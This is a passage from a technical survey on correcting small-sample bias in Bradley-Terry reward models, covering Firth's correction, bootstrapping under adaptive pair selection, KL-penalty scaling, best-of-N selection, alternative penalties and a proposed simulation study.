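2. Treat these scores as the truth and simulate a new assessment. Keep the original first round of pairs, which did not depend on any answers, and let the rule choose all later pairs from the simulated answers.
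3. Fit the scores again with the same penalty.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, 40 times in their tests, and average the new scores.
5. Subtract from each original score the amount by which this average exceeds it.

This is a bootstrap correction, in which the penalty keeps every simulated fit finite. With Swiss pairing, the correction brought the bias close to zero for all three distributions and substantially reduced the average error. It worked well whichever penalty was used for the first fit. With random pairing, it offered little advantage over a penalty alone. The simulated assessments also provide confidence intervals that do not depend on large-sample formulas.

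The method requires knowing the exact selection rule. Hamilton and Tawn could not apply it to the essays because nobody had published the details of the scheduling algorithm. When the rule is unknown, they tentatively suggest the α-adjustment with α = 0.5.

The bootstrap can also fail when there are very few answers. In the stopping example, an exact calculation shows that it raises the average margin from 1.49 to 1.54, further from the true 1.39. After five straight wins, the fitted margin is 2.40, the largest the rule can produce. Every simulated margin is therefore 2.40 or lower, so the bootstrap estimates a downward bias and raises the margin to 2.72. Hamilton and Tawn's simulations had 20 comparisons per item, so they do not cover samples this small.

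### Reward models with shared features

The argument about the likelihood and the gap in Firth's derivation both apply unchanged to a reward model with shared features. No published study appears to have measured the size of the resulting bias. The essay data had a κ of about 0.14, close to the 0.15 of Shenfeld and colleagues' setting, but an essay's score depends heavily on its own few comparisons, whereas every comparison can inform a shared weight. The determinant rule also favors large feature differences as well as close contests, so it need not produce the long run of near-ties with which Firth's correction failed under Swiss pairing.

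A developer can avoid the problem by choosing pairs without looking at this user's answers, for example by maximising the determinant of XᵀX, which depends only on the features, or by using a fixed questionnaire like that of Thonet and colleagues. Firth's derivation then holds as before. However, in Shen, Sun and Ton's experiments, maximising the determinant of XᵀX did less well than maximising the full determinant.

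Another way is to label each selected pair twice. The confidence bounds that Zhao and Jun use are valid only for pairs chosen independently of the labels, so their main algorithm selects pairs adaptively, asks people about those pairs again, and fits the final weights only to the new answers. Firth's correction should suit the new answers, since the pairs were fixed before those answers were collected. But the new answers are not independent if the same person remembers the first ones. Also, a user willing to answer 15 questions may not answer 30.

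The bootstrap needs no extra labels, and a developer who wrote the selection code can rerun it. With a frozen network and a few dozen weights, 40 reruns take little time. They take much longer if the network is retrained after every batch, and the features then change from one simulation to the next. An equivalent of the α-adjustment would add small, equal fractions of a win and a loss to pairs drawn at random from the whole pool of responses, including pairs the rule avoids. That should limit the scale for the same reason it did with the essays, but neither the method nor the right amount has been tested on a reward model.

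## What a corrected reward changes in the trained policy

Correcting the weights is worthwhile only if it changes which responses people receive, whether the developer trains a policy on the reward or uses it to pick the best of several responses. An error in the overall scale of the reward usually does little harm, because the developer can cancel it with a setting that needs tuning anyway. Firth's correction sometimes repairs a wrong ranking of two responses, which no such setting can fix, but the correction can't make up for a lack of comparisons.

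### Reward scale and the KL penalty

Policy training usually starts from an existing model, called the reference policy π_ref, and penalises the new policy π for moving away from it. For a given prompt, the developer maximises

E_π[r(y)] − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where E_π is the average over responses y drawn from π. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the same responses. It is zero when the two policies are identical, and τ sets the strength of the penalty.

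Lambert derives the best policy in a few steps. Let Z be the sum of π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/τ) over all responses, and define

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/τ) / Z.

These probabilities sum to one, so π\* is a policy. Substituting it into the objective gives τ log Z − τ KL(π ‖ π\*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is largest when π equals π\*. The optimum is therefore proportional to the reference policy times exp(r/τ).

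*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) notes that training adds (r(A) − r(B))/τ to the log-odds of producing A rather than B. If the reference policy produces both equally often, r(A) − r(B) is 1.39 and τ is 0.5, the trained policy favours A by 16 to 1. If small-sample bias inflates every reward by a factor of 1.5, close to the 1.499 found at five comparisons per weight, the odds become 64 to 1. Raising τ from 0.5 to 0.75 brings them back to 16 to 1.

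Multiplying rewards by 1.5 has the same effect as dividing τ by 1.5, since both give exp(1.5r/τ). This also holds before training reaches the optimum, because the two objectives differ only by a constant factor at every policy. That matters because two procedures with the same optimum can give different results in practice. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared a smaller τ with repeatedly resetting the reference policy, which in theory has the same optimum. The learned reward matched the prediction, but the true reward was significantly higher with resets.

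A developer who tunes τ by testing the trained policy, or by aiming for a fixed divergence from the reference, will therefore cancel a uniform scale error without noticing it. Experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, 2022) support this. In their setup, the true reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, whatever the KL penalty, so the penalty acted like early stopping. They warn that this result may be sensitive to other training settings.

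The reward's scale matters more when the developer uses one value of τ for many users. Users with fewer comparisons tend to have more inflated rewards, so their policies move further from the reference than their preferences justify. Scale also matters when the developer adds the fitted reward to another one, such as a penalty for unsafe answers, because inflation changes their relative weight. Firth's correction should help in both cases, although nobody appears to have measured by how much.

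*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes normalising rewards before policy training as common practice. Normalising removes the inflation, but it also removes real differences in how strongly users feel. Without normalisation, shrinking the rewards can slow policy training. Razin and colleagues prove that training is slow when the rewards of likely responses vary little, and dividing every reward by 1.5 cuts their variance by a factor of 2.25.

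An unbiased margin does not give an unbiased preference probability or an unbiased policy. When τ = 1 and the reference policy produces A and B equally often, the trained policy produces A with exactly the fitted preference probability. In the earlier example of five comparisons, where A's true win rate is 80 per cent, that probability averages 80 per cent under maximum likelihood and 75 per cent under Firth's correction. At τ = 0.5, a policy trained on the true margin would produce A 94 per cent of the time, compared with averages of 87 per cent under maximum likelihood and 85 per cent under Firth's correction. In this example, the correction makes the average policy slightly worse even though it improves the average margin.

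### When the correction changes the order

Best-of-N sampling generates N responses and returns the one with the highest reward, without training the policy. Only the order of the rewards affects the choice, so multiplying every reward by the same positive number never changes it, as Gao and colleagues point out.

Firth's correction can change how responses are ranked when some have many more comparisons than others. Suppose A has beaten a baseline response in its only comparison, and B has beaten the same baseline in nine of ten. Maximum likelihood gives A an infinite margin over the baseline and B a margin of 2.20, so A ranks first. With Firth's correction, the margins are 1.10 for A and 1.85 for B, which puts B first.

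| Wins against the baseline | Maximum likelihood margin | Firth's margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | infinite | 1.10 |
| 2 of 2 | infinite | 1.61 |
| 3 of 3 | infinite | 1.95 |
| 7 of 10 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| 8 of 10 | 1.39 | 1.22 |
| 9 of 10 | 2.20 | 1.85 |

Changing the penalty strength τ cannot correct the maximum likelihood ranking, because the optimal policy puts all its probability on A at every value of τ. With Firth's margins, τ = 1 and a reference policy that produces all three responses equally often, the trained policy produces B 61 per cent of the time, A 29 per cent and the baseline 10 per cent.

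Whether the new order is better depends on the true win rates. If B wins 90 per cent of the time and A only half the time, maximum likelihood ranks A first in 33 per cent of samples and gives both an infinite reward, a tie, in another 17 per cent. Firth's correction ranks A first in only 4 per cent. If the true win rates are swapped, maximum likelihood fails to rank A first in 10 per cent of samples and Firth's correction fails in 14 per cent. The correction therefore prevents many errors in the first case but adds a few in the second.

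The correction does not penalise uncertainty in general. A response that won its only comparison still ranks above one that won seven of ten. A response that lost its only comparison has a margin of −1.10 and ranks above one that lost nine of ten.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, describe a case that the correction does not solve. One response has a true reward of 1 and two others have 0. People compare the good response 1,000 times with the first poor one and once with the second. The second poor response has a 0.27 probability of winning its only comparison. If it wins, maximum likelihood places it infinitely far above the good one. Firth's correction reduces that margin to 1.10 but leaves the order wrong. At τ = 1, with a uniform reference policy, the corrected policy then has an average true reward of 0.23, compared with 0 under maximum likelihood and 0.33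 for the untrained reference. If the good response wins instead, the corrected policy averages 0.59 and the uncorrected one 0.73. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) proves that one lucky comparison can also mislead maximum likelihood when the weights are bounded and responses share features.

A KL penalty does not reliably prevent this kind of error. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, studied methods that train a policy directly on preferences, including direct preference optimization. They constructed problems with three responses in which a poor response has very few comparisons. On these problems, the methods lose more than 0.15 of reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, with a probability of at least 10 per cent, however large the dataset. A good response that loses its only comparison can also become much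 less likely after training, even if the reference policy already favoured it.

### Selecting the highest estimate

Choosing the response with the highest estimated reward favours overestimates, even when each estimate is unbiased. A response can have the highest estimate because it is good or because the error in its estimate happens to be positive, so the errors for chosen responses are positive on average. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed this for decisions in general.

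Suppose ten responses are all exactly as good as a baseline, and people compare each response with the baseline ten times. Every true margin is zero, and Firth's estimate of each margin averages exactly zero over repeated samples. But the highest of the ten estimates averages 0.97, which would mean a 73 per cent chance of beating the baseline. With 100 responses, the highest estimate averages 1.74.

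If every response has the same number of comparisons, this overestimate makes the forecast too optimistic but need not lead to a worse choice. *Valuing Winners* (2026) makes this distinction for randomised experiments, where the loss depends only on the option chosen. The choice gets worse when some estimates are noisier than others, because the noisiest reach the top most often. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives an example from Pennsylvania school rankings, where the smallest 3 per cent of schools took six of the top 50 places, four times their proportional share.

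Firth's correction only slightly reduces the tendency of responses with few comparisons to get the highest estimates. If 100 responses are all as good as the baseline, and half have two comparisons each and half have 20, then in 94 per cent of samples every response with the top corrected estimate has only two comparisons. The correction adds half a win and half a loss to each response's record, which is much smaller than the random variation in two comparisons.

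Removing the selection effect requires knowing how much the true rewards vary. Gao and colleagues give the formula for a normally distributed true reward with independent normal noise. The expected true gain over the average reward equals the estimated gain multiplied by the true rewards' share of the total variance, which is the true variance plus the noise variance. If the two variances are equal, half of the estimated gain is real. Firth's correction does not use the true variance, unlike the Bayesian methods that estimate it.

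### Responses unlike those compared

Policy training often produces responses unlike any in the comparison data. Firth's correction adds wins and losses only to pairs that people have already compared, so it provides no evidence about other kinds of response.

Suppose length is the only feature, and the two responses in each of 40 pairs differ in length by a tenth of a unit. The person prefers the longer one 24 times, which could easily happen by chance. The maximum likelihood weight on length is 4.05 and Firth's is 3.95. A policy that learns to write responses three units longer would gain 12.2 in reward under the maximum likelihood fit and 11.9 under Firth's, with a standard error of about 9.7 under either. Both fits imply odds of more than 100,000 to 1 that the person would prefer the much longer response, although the responses they compared differed by only a tenth of a unit.

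Misspecification makes this worse, since the relationship between length and preference may not stay linear. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a model that is accurate, stable and calibrated on randomly assigned past treatments. The model's top-ranked treatment has an estimated outcome of at least half the true maximum but an actual outcome of zero. A correction for small-sample bias would not remove this error.

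### Overoptimisation with few labels

Overoptimisation means that the true reward stalls or falls while the learned reward keeps rising. Researchers usually study it by using a large "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model labels the comparisons, a smaller "proxy" model learns from them, and the gold model then scores the responses chosen with the proxy.

Gao and colleagues used a gold model of 6 billion parameters and proxies of 3 million to 3 billion. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance, and optimising against them produced little gold reward. More data raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimisation. Training on four times as much data improved results substantially, while four passes over the same data made no difference, so the small datasets gave poor results because they held too little information, not because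 training was too short.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained proxy reward models with 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They tested each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, using best-of-N sampling and reweighting by exp(r/τ), and recorded the highest gold reward reached at any N or τ. This peak grew roughly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, √(log M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation, log M explained 99.0 per cent, and a straight line in M explained 57.1 per cent. The trend persisted when labels were sampled from the Bradley-Terry model, which reversed a third of them.

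Uniform scale errors cannot explain these results, because best-of-N sampling ignores scale and choosing the best value of τ cancels it. The losses came from ranking responses in the wrong order, and poor prompt coverage is a likely cause. Aouad and colleagues enlarged their datasets by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so their smallest dataset covered only two prompts. That dataset also allowed only one update of the proxy's weights, so the effects of poor coverage and too little training cannot be separated in this experiment.

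The theory in the same paper isolates coverage. It assumes that the rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and any other response has only the average expected reward. Even perfect knowledge of the compared responses therefore limits the gain to

σ √(2 log(1 + 2M)),

if all of them are suitable answers to the prompt. The limit is 3.8σ for 600 comparisons and 5.2σ for 300,000, and it holds however the developer fits the reward, so no correction can raise it. It does not apply directly to a linear reward model, where shared features let a comparison of two responses inform the rewards of others.

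Errors at the very top of the ranking are enough to cause harm. In a synthetic test in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) used a proxy that agreed with the true reward except among its top 5 per cent of 60,000 responses, where they reversed the relationship. From about N = 50, choosing a response at random with weights exp(r/τ) gave a true reward 10 per cent higher than ordinary best-of-N. This softer choice limits the damage from a wrong ranking but doesn't correct the ranking, and tuning it required samples of the true reward.

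These experiments used hundreds to hundreds of thousands of comparisons and mostly trained whole networks. The experiment closest in size to a personal reward model is a simulation by Zhu and colleagues. It used 60 comparisons among 10 or 20 options, and most of those comparisons were between the same two options. The true reward fell as they weakened the KL penalty, both for maximum likelihood and for a version that subtracts a margin for uncertainty, but they ran only one random sample. The failure came from options with hardly any comparisons, so Firth's correction would have made the estimates finite but would often have left the wrong option ranked highest.

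## Choosing a correction and testing whether it helps

Several alternatives to Firth's correction are easier to fit, and some of them estimate the weights with a smaller squared error but introduce some bias. The better choice depends on how the developer uses the reward, and no published comparison seems to have measured how the methods affect a trained policy.

### Penalties on each weight

The most common competitor is ridge, which maximises

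ℓ(θ) − (λ/2) Σ θ_j².

The ridge estimate is the posterior mode when each weight has a normal prior with mean zero and variance 1/λ. Any positive λ gives a single finite solution, even when the data are separated or there are fewer comparisons than weights. *DSArena* (2026) uses ridge to rank AI data-science agents from human preferences. Liu and colleagues use it with λ = 0.05 to score the models that language-model judges compare.

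Ridge can behave much like Firth's correction if λ is set to d/4, where d is the number of features. When margins are modest and leverages similar, the gradient of the Jeffreys penalty is about −(κ/4) XᵀXθ. If the features are also uncorrelated and each has a root mean square of 1 across the comparisons, this equals −(d/4)θ, the gradient of a ridge penalty with λ = d/4. A model with six features would need λ = 1.5, whereas scikit-learn's default is 1 for any number of features.

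The match is only approximate, because for large margins the ridge penalty grows quadratically and the Jeffreys penalty grows linearly. For one pair compared five times, with a true margin of 1.39, the average estimated margin is 1.18 under ridge with λ = 1/4 and 1.28 under Firth's correction. Firth's average is closer to the true margin, but ridge has the lower mean squared error, 0.64 compared with 0.79.

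The log-F(1,1) penalty needs no tuned constant. It maximises

ℓ(θ) + Σ [ θ_j/2 − log(1 + e^(θ_j)) ],

which amounts to adding, for each feature, half a win and half a loss in an imaginary comparison where the responses differ by one unit of that feature and nothing else. A developer can therefore fit it by appending a few weighted rows to the data. Like Firth's correction at full rank, it adds d comparisons in total. Firth's correction spreads them over the real comparisons according to leverage, while log-F assigns one to each feature, so it also works when there are fewer comparisons than weights. With one pair and a single feature x = 1, the two methods are identical.

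A third option is a Cauchy prior, whose penalty is −Σ log(1 + (θ_j/2.5)²) in the version that Puhr and colleagues tested. It penalises a few large weights less than ridge does.

Changing a feature's units changes the margins fitted with the log-F and ridge penalties, but not with Firth's. In the earlier example, three answers favoured the more detailed response, and Firth's margin was 1.95. Log-F gives the same margin, as does ridge with λ = 0.193. If the developer records detail in units half as large, each difference becomes 2 instead of 1. Firth's margin stays at 1.95, but log-F's rises to 2.91 and ridge's to 2.99.

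Dividing each feature by its typical size removes this dependence, although the answers still change if the developer replaces two features with their sum and difference. Standard software often subtracts the mean as well, which would be a mistake with feature differences because their signs depend on which response the file lists first. The developer should only divide by the root mean square.

### Is the Jeffreys prior anyone's belief?

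Sander Greenland and Mohammad Ali Mansournia proposed log-F(1,1) in 2015 as a better default than the Jeffreys prior because they wanted one that is simple to fit and interpret. The Jeffreys prior depends on the features in the dataset, including their correlations, so adding or removing one feature can change the implied prior for the others in ways that are hard to see. It is also hard to work out from the Jeffreys prior how large a weight is likely to be.

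For example, suppose some pairs differ by one unit in detail alone and the rest by one unit in politeness alone. The Jeffreys prior then treats the two weights as independent, each with a standard deviation of 3.14. If the developer replaces the politeness pairs with pairs that differ in both features, the standard deviation of the politeness weight rises to 4.44, and the two weights have a correlation of −0.71. The prior changes only because the developer chose different pairs, and an opinion about the value of politeness should not depend on that choice.

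Firth derived the penalty from a calculation of bias, not to express a prior belief. The bias of maximum likelihood depends on which pairs people compare, so a penalty that cancels it must depend on them too. In the second design, the politeness weight is the difference between two margins, so its bias is the difference between their biases. A penalty fixed before the developer chose the pairs could not cancel the leading term of the bias in both designs.

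Log-F also loses much of its simplicity when the features come from a neural network. A developer can say what one point on a politeness scale means, but one unit of the 700th component of a hidden state has no meaning, so a prior on its weight is no easier to interpret than the Jeffreys prior. Log-F(1,1) is also an odd belief if taken literally, because it gives even odds that one of two responses differing by one unit in a single feature would win more than 85 per cent of the time.

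But the reply helps only developers who want unbiased weights. A company that has already fitted rewards for many users knows roughly how their weights vary, and a new user's 15 answers are too few to ignore that knowledge. If earlier users' weights have mean θ₀ and covariance matrix C, the natural penalty is

−½ (θ − θ₀)ᵀ C⁻¹ (θ − θ₀).

A prior with mean θ₀ and covariance C, estimated from earlier users, pulls the estimate for a new user towards the average user instead of towards indifference. The features' units do not matter, because θ₀ and C change with them. This prior should have lower squared error than Firth's correction if the new user resembles the earlier ones. For an unusual user, it introduces a bias that Firth's correction would not.

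### Bias, squared error and calibration in simulations

Puhr and colleagues provide a detailed comparison of these penalties. They simulated medical datasets with ten features, 500 to 3,000 patients and outcomes that occurred in 1 to 10 per cent of cases. There were 45 scenarios with 1,000 datasets each, and they chose the ridge penalty for each dataset with a version of the Akaike criterion. The table shows two scenarios with 500 patients and an outcome rate of 10 per cent. The first number in each cell is for true weights of half size and the second for full size:

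| Method | Average absolute bias | Root mean squared error | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 0.007 / 0.021 | 0.188 / 0.203 | 0.61 / 0.87 |
| Firth | 0.003 / 0.003 | 0.178 / 0.191 | 0.64 / 0.91 |
| Log-F(1,1) | 0.005 / 0.009 | 0.183 / 0.196 | 0.62 / 0.88 |
| Cauchy | 0.008 / 0.010 | 0.177 / 0.189 | 0.63 / 0.90 |
| Tuned ridge | 0.092 / 0.075 | 0.143 / 0.190 | 1.16 / 1.02 |

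The bias and error refer to standardised weights. Firth's slope is for FLIC, the version with a refitted intercept.

Firth's correction had the smallest bias in 28 of the 36 scenarios with nonzero weights. Ridge had far more bias but usually a smaller squared error. Its predicted probabilities were the most accurate in all but one scenario, with errors up to 52 per cent below those of the next best method. But its confidence intervals were too wide when the true weights were zero and too narrow when the weights were moderate or large.

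Firth's weights are almost unbiased, but noise in them makes the predicted log-odds too spread out, which pulls the calibration slope below 1. The slope is roughly the true margins' share of the total variance, γ²/(γ² + s²), as in Gao and colleagues' formula for the highest estimate. The error variance s² is usually 4κ or more. With Shenfeld and colleagues' κ of 0.15 and γ = 1, even unbiased weights would have a slope of only about 0.6.

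Correcting this requires shrinking the weights more than Firth's correction does, by an amount that depends on γ. Tuned ridge estimates that amount with mixed success. Its slope averaged 1.16 in the half-size scenario, but the standard deviation across datasets was 0.53, compared with 0.16 for Firth's correction. On some datasets, it shrank the weights far too much. The tuning should be even less stable with 15 or 40 answers instead of 500.

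The scenarios may also have favoured ridge, because the true weights were all of similar size. Puhr and colleagues note that ridge can push the weight on an irrelevant feature away from zero if that feature is correlated with an important one. A reward model fitted with ridge could therefore score answers higher for being long, because accurate answers tend to be long.

### Averaging over the posterior

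Instead of choosing one set of weights, a Bayesian developer averages the predicted preference over all plausible weights:

P(first response wins) = ∫ σ(θᵀx) p(θ | data) dθ.

If the prior correctly describes the population of users, this average has the smallest expected squared error of any estimate of the probability. The developer has to choose the prior, and that choice also determines whether the features' units affect the estimate.

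Shen and colleagues separate the direction of the weights from their scale. They give the weights, which are non-negative and sum to one, a symmetric Dirichlet prior, and they divide the reward difference by a temperature. The temperature's prior has a median of 2 and a 90 per cent range from about 0.4 to 10, so the data largely determine the estimate of how consistent a user is. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) places a Beta prior, such as the uniform distribution, on the preference probability itself and trains a network to output both a score and a measure of confidence. For comparative judgement, *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) argues that a Bayesian model also gives a full distribution over ranks, which maximum likelihood does not.

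For one pair with s wins in n comparisons, the exact average win probability under the Jeffreys prior is (s + ½)/(n + 1), the same probability that Firth's margin implies. King and Zeng's approximation for rare events, which places a normal distribution around the corrected weights, can give a different probability. With four wins out of five, the exact average is 0.75 but the approximation gives 0.70, twice as far from the observed 0.80. In Puhr and colleagues' simulations, this approximation had the largest errors in predicted probability in almost every scenario.

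### Pessimistic estimates

A pessimistic estimate deliberately understates rewards that the data determine poorly. If x is a response's features minus those of a baseline, the estimate is

θᵀx − c √(xᵀ I(θ)⁻¹ x),

where the square root is the usual standard error and c sets the degree of caution. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* uses a penalty of this kind. It proves that the resulting policy is close to the best one if the comparisons cover the best policy's responses well.

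Pessimism can fix a ranking that Firth's correction leaves wrong. In the earlier example, a response with one win out of one ranked above a response with seven out of ten, at 1.10 against 0.76. Their standard errors are 2.31 and 0.68. Subtracting one standard error from each estimate (c = 1) gives −1.21 and 0.08, so the better-tested response ranks first. The drawback is that pessimism also penalizes good responses that have had few comparisons. One that lost its only comparison drops from −1.10 to −3.41.

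A developer can combine the two methods, because Firth's weights give a finite estimate and standard error where maximum likelihood gives neither. The final numbers would be biased downwards on purpose, so the developer should use them to choose responses, not to report how strongly people prefer those responses.

### Artificial opponents and wider limits

When each item has its own score, Glickman offers two ways to add artificial results. The pseudo-games described earlier, with *a* wins and *a* losses for every pair, add *a* Σ log(p_jk(1 − p_jk)) to the log-likelihood, where p_jk is the probability that item j beats item k. The second method adds a phantom player with a score of zero, against whom each item wins and loses ρ times. The phantom player also fixes the overall level of the scores, which pseudo-games leave undetermined. Both methods resemble ridge for small score differences,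 but their penalties grow only linearly for large ones. On the 2,430 games of the 2025 Major League Baseball season, the tuned versions closely reproduced ridge's estimates.

Firth's correction provides defaults for both *a* and ρ. When K items are closely matched and every pair meets equally often, it adds 1/K of a win and 1/K of a loss to each pair, so the default *a* is 1/K. The phantom player has about the same effect with ρ = 1. These values no longer match Firth's correction when the schedule is uneven or the items differ greatly.

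*Stretching the Effectiveness of MLE from Accuracy to Bias for Pairwise Comparisons* (Wang, Shah and Ravi, 2019) examines a different source of bias. Theorists often assume that every true score lies between −R and R and restrict maximum likelihood to that range. The estimate for an item whose true score is R can then be too low but never too high. The paper's remedy is to keep maximum likelihood but widen the limit to some R′ > R.

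If people compare every pair of K items m times, the worst bias with the original limit is at least of order 1/√(Km). Any wider limit reduces the worst bias to at most order (log K + log m)/(Km), and the squared error still shrinks at the optimal rate. In a simulation with 25 items, five comparisons per pair and true scores from −1 to 1, widening the limit to 2 greatly reduced the largest bias.

Wang and colleagues criticise corrections like Firth's because removing the first term of an infinite series does not guarantee that the rest is small. Their own theorem has unspecified constants and applies only when K and m are large enough. In small samples, the limit placed on the margin strongly affects the estimate. For one pair compared five times with q = 0.8, the true margin is 1.39. Restricting the estimated margin to at most L gives an average estimate of about 0.62 + 0.33L for any L of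 1.39 or more. That average is 1.08 when L is 1.39 and 1.53 when L is twice as large.

| Method | Quantity maximised or reported | Guarantee | What to tune | Do feature units matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firth | ℓ + ½ log det I(θ) | No leading bias if the model is correct; finite at full rank | Nothing | No |
| Ridge | ℓ − (λ/2) Σ θ_j² | Always finite | λ | Yes |
| Log-F(1,1) | ℓ + Σ [θ_j/2 − log(1 + e^(θ_j))] | Always finite | Nothing | Yes |
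| Cauchy | ℓ − Σ log(1 + (θ_j/2.5)²) | Always finite | The 2.5 | Yes |
| Posterior average | Average of σ(θᵀx) | Lowest expected squared error if the prior is right | The prior | Depends on the prior |
| Pessimism | θᵀx minus c standard errors | Good policy if the data cover the best responses | c | No, with Firth's weights |
| Pseudo-games | ℓ + a Σ log(p_jk(1 − p_jk)) | Always finite | a | Item scores only |
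| Phantom player | ℓ + ρ Σ log(σ(r_j)(1 − σ(r_j))) | Finite, with a fixed level | ρ | Item scores only |
| Stretched likelihood | ℓ, with scores limited to ±R′ | Lower rate of bias in large tournaments | R′ | Item scores only |

### Tests on preferences and choices

No published study appears to have used Firth's correction to fit a reward model and then trained an AI system on the result. In the closest test, Li and Xu studied a Bradley-Terry model whose scores depend on a utility function with several parameters. They split the error of the maximum likelihood estimate into an ordinary random part, a leading bias and a remainder.

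Between 450 and 900 comparisons, the total error of maximum likelihood was still falling at the same rate as its bias. With Firth's correction, the total error between 150 and 450 comparisons was about as large as maximum likelihood's bias alone. Beyond 450, it approached the Cramér-Rao bound, the smallest error an unbiased estimator can have. Li and Xu conclude that Firth's correction is "a more reliable default" when the questions are fixed in advance.

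They also conjecture that the correction is close to the best possible once the number of comparisons exceeds some multiple of d^(3/2). Since d^(3/2) is about 15 for six weights and 181 for 32, the conjecture may apply to a small personal reward but probably not to one with 32 features and 50 answers. Li and Xu know of no finite-sample error bounds for the correction when there are many features.

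Liu and colleagues applied the Jeffreys penalty to preference data to estimate how strongly each language-model judge favours the first response it sees. Two of the 18 judges produced separated data, for which maximum likelihood would have given an infinite position effect. The penalised estimates were finite, and both judges' net preference for the first response was about 0.94. Liu and colleagues did not compare results with and without the Jeffreys penalty, and they fitted the candidates' scores with a ridge penalty.

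In marketing research, Kessels, Jones and Goos (2019) adapted Firth's correction to models of human choice fitted from small datasets. *Using Firth's method for model estimation and market segmentation* reports that the correction gives useful estimates when the data are separated. Their earlier working paper, *An argument for preferring Firth bias-adjusted estimates*, also covers models fitted to a single person and finds that the correction usually lowers the variance too. This is encouraging evidence for personal rewards because choosing between products resembles choosing between answers, although product attributes are far simpler than a language model's features.

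In educational testing with adaptive selection, *Analytically Corrected Bayesian Modularization for Local Item Calibration* (2026) estimated the slopes of new test questions, which measure how sharply the questions distinguish strong students from weak ones. With 50 pilot students under adaptive routing, Firth's penalty reduced the median bias of the slope from 0.19 to 0.02 and the mean squared error from 1.20 to 0.76. With 250 students, the errors with and without the penalty differed by less than 5 per cent, and with 1,000 they were indistinguishable.

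The correction worked here but failed on adaptively paired essays. The results probably differ because the routing here depended mainly on answers to other questions, whereas the essay software chose pairs using the same judgements that later determined the scores.

### A test on known rewards

A simulation could settle most of the open questions with little compute. It should use real features, because theory already covers normally distributed ones. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* fits reward models to fixed embeddings, which are a language model's numerical summaries of a prompt and response. A researcher could take such embeddings for a large pool of responses and reduce them to 4, 8, 32 or 128 features using separate data. The researcher could then draw true weights at random, scale them so that the margins have a standard deviation of 0.5, 1 or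 2, and simulate 15, 40, 100, 400 and 1,600 comparisons.

A second set of runs should take the true rewards from a large existing reward model, so that no linear weights are exactly right. The researcher can then measure bias against the best-fitting weights, computed from the known probabilities of all pairs in the pool.

Liu and colleagues' simulation is a convenient way to generate correlated labels. It draws one normal variable shared by all labels on the same pair and another for each label. It multiplies these by √ρ and √(1 − ρ) respectively, adds them, and converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1. The first response wins if that number is below q_i. Each label then favours the first response with probability exactly q_i, while ρ controls how often repeated labels agree. In their simulation, ρ = 0.6 reduced the coverage of ordinary 95 per cent intervals to about 83 per cent. Only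 repeats of one pair in one order should share a variable, because sharing it across different pairs would act as a preference for the first position. The researcher should represent lasting differences in taste by giving each annotator slightly different weights.

Half the runs should use random pairs and half D-optimal selection. All methods should receive the same selected pairs, so that differences in the data don't hide differences between the estimators. The methods should include maximum likelihood with a stated stopping rule, Firth's correction, uniform label smoothing, log-F, posterior averaging, and ridge with both λ = d/4 and a tuned λ. Runs with repeated labels should also include the empirical adjustment, and adaptive runs should also include the bootstrap.

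Most of the measurements can be exact. Since the true preference probability p of every held-out pair is known, the expected log loss is −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q), with no need to draw labels. The researcher should also record:

- the average error and mean squared error of the margins on random pairs
- the calibration slope and the rank correlation with the true rewards
- the average true reward when each response in the pool has probability proportional to exp(r/τ), and when best-of-N picks the response.

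Comparing two ways of setting τ is the most informative part of the design. Each method should run once with a single τ for all simulated users and once with a τ tuned for that method and user. If Firth's correction beats maximum likelihood only with the shared τ, its benefit comes from the scale of the reward, but if it also wins with the tuned τ, it has improved the ranking of responses. Tuned ridge is harder to beat than maximum likelihood, and Firth's correction could well achieve lower true reward than ridge, though with less bias.

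The simulation needs many repetitions. With one pair compared 20 times, the bias is 0.09 and the standard error of each estimate is about 0.56. An average over 100 datasets would have a standard error of 0.056, too large to measure that bias, but 3,000 datasets would reduce it to 0.01. With a few dozen weights, each fit takes a fraction of a second.

A real person's true weights are unknown, but 500 answers from one volunteer are enough to estimate them closely. The researcher can fit the model to many random subsets of 20 answers, with and without Firth's correction, and compare the average margins with those from all 500. If maximum likelihood inflates the margins and Firth's correction does not, only the uncorrected averages will be larger than the 500-answer margins. A dozen paid volunteers would be enough for a first test.

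### Why infinite estimates must stay in the results

Researchers often drop samples in which maximum likelihood gives an infinite estimate. Puhr and colleagues did so harmlessly, because at most 4 of their 1,000 datasets per scenario were separated. With five comparisons and q = 0.8, a third of the samples disappear, and the conclusion reverses:

| True margin 1.39 | Maximum likelihood | Firth |
|---|---|---|
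| Average over all samples | No finite value | 1.28 |
| Average over samples with finite maximum likelihood estimates | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Mean squared error over those samples | 0.61 | 0.67 |

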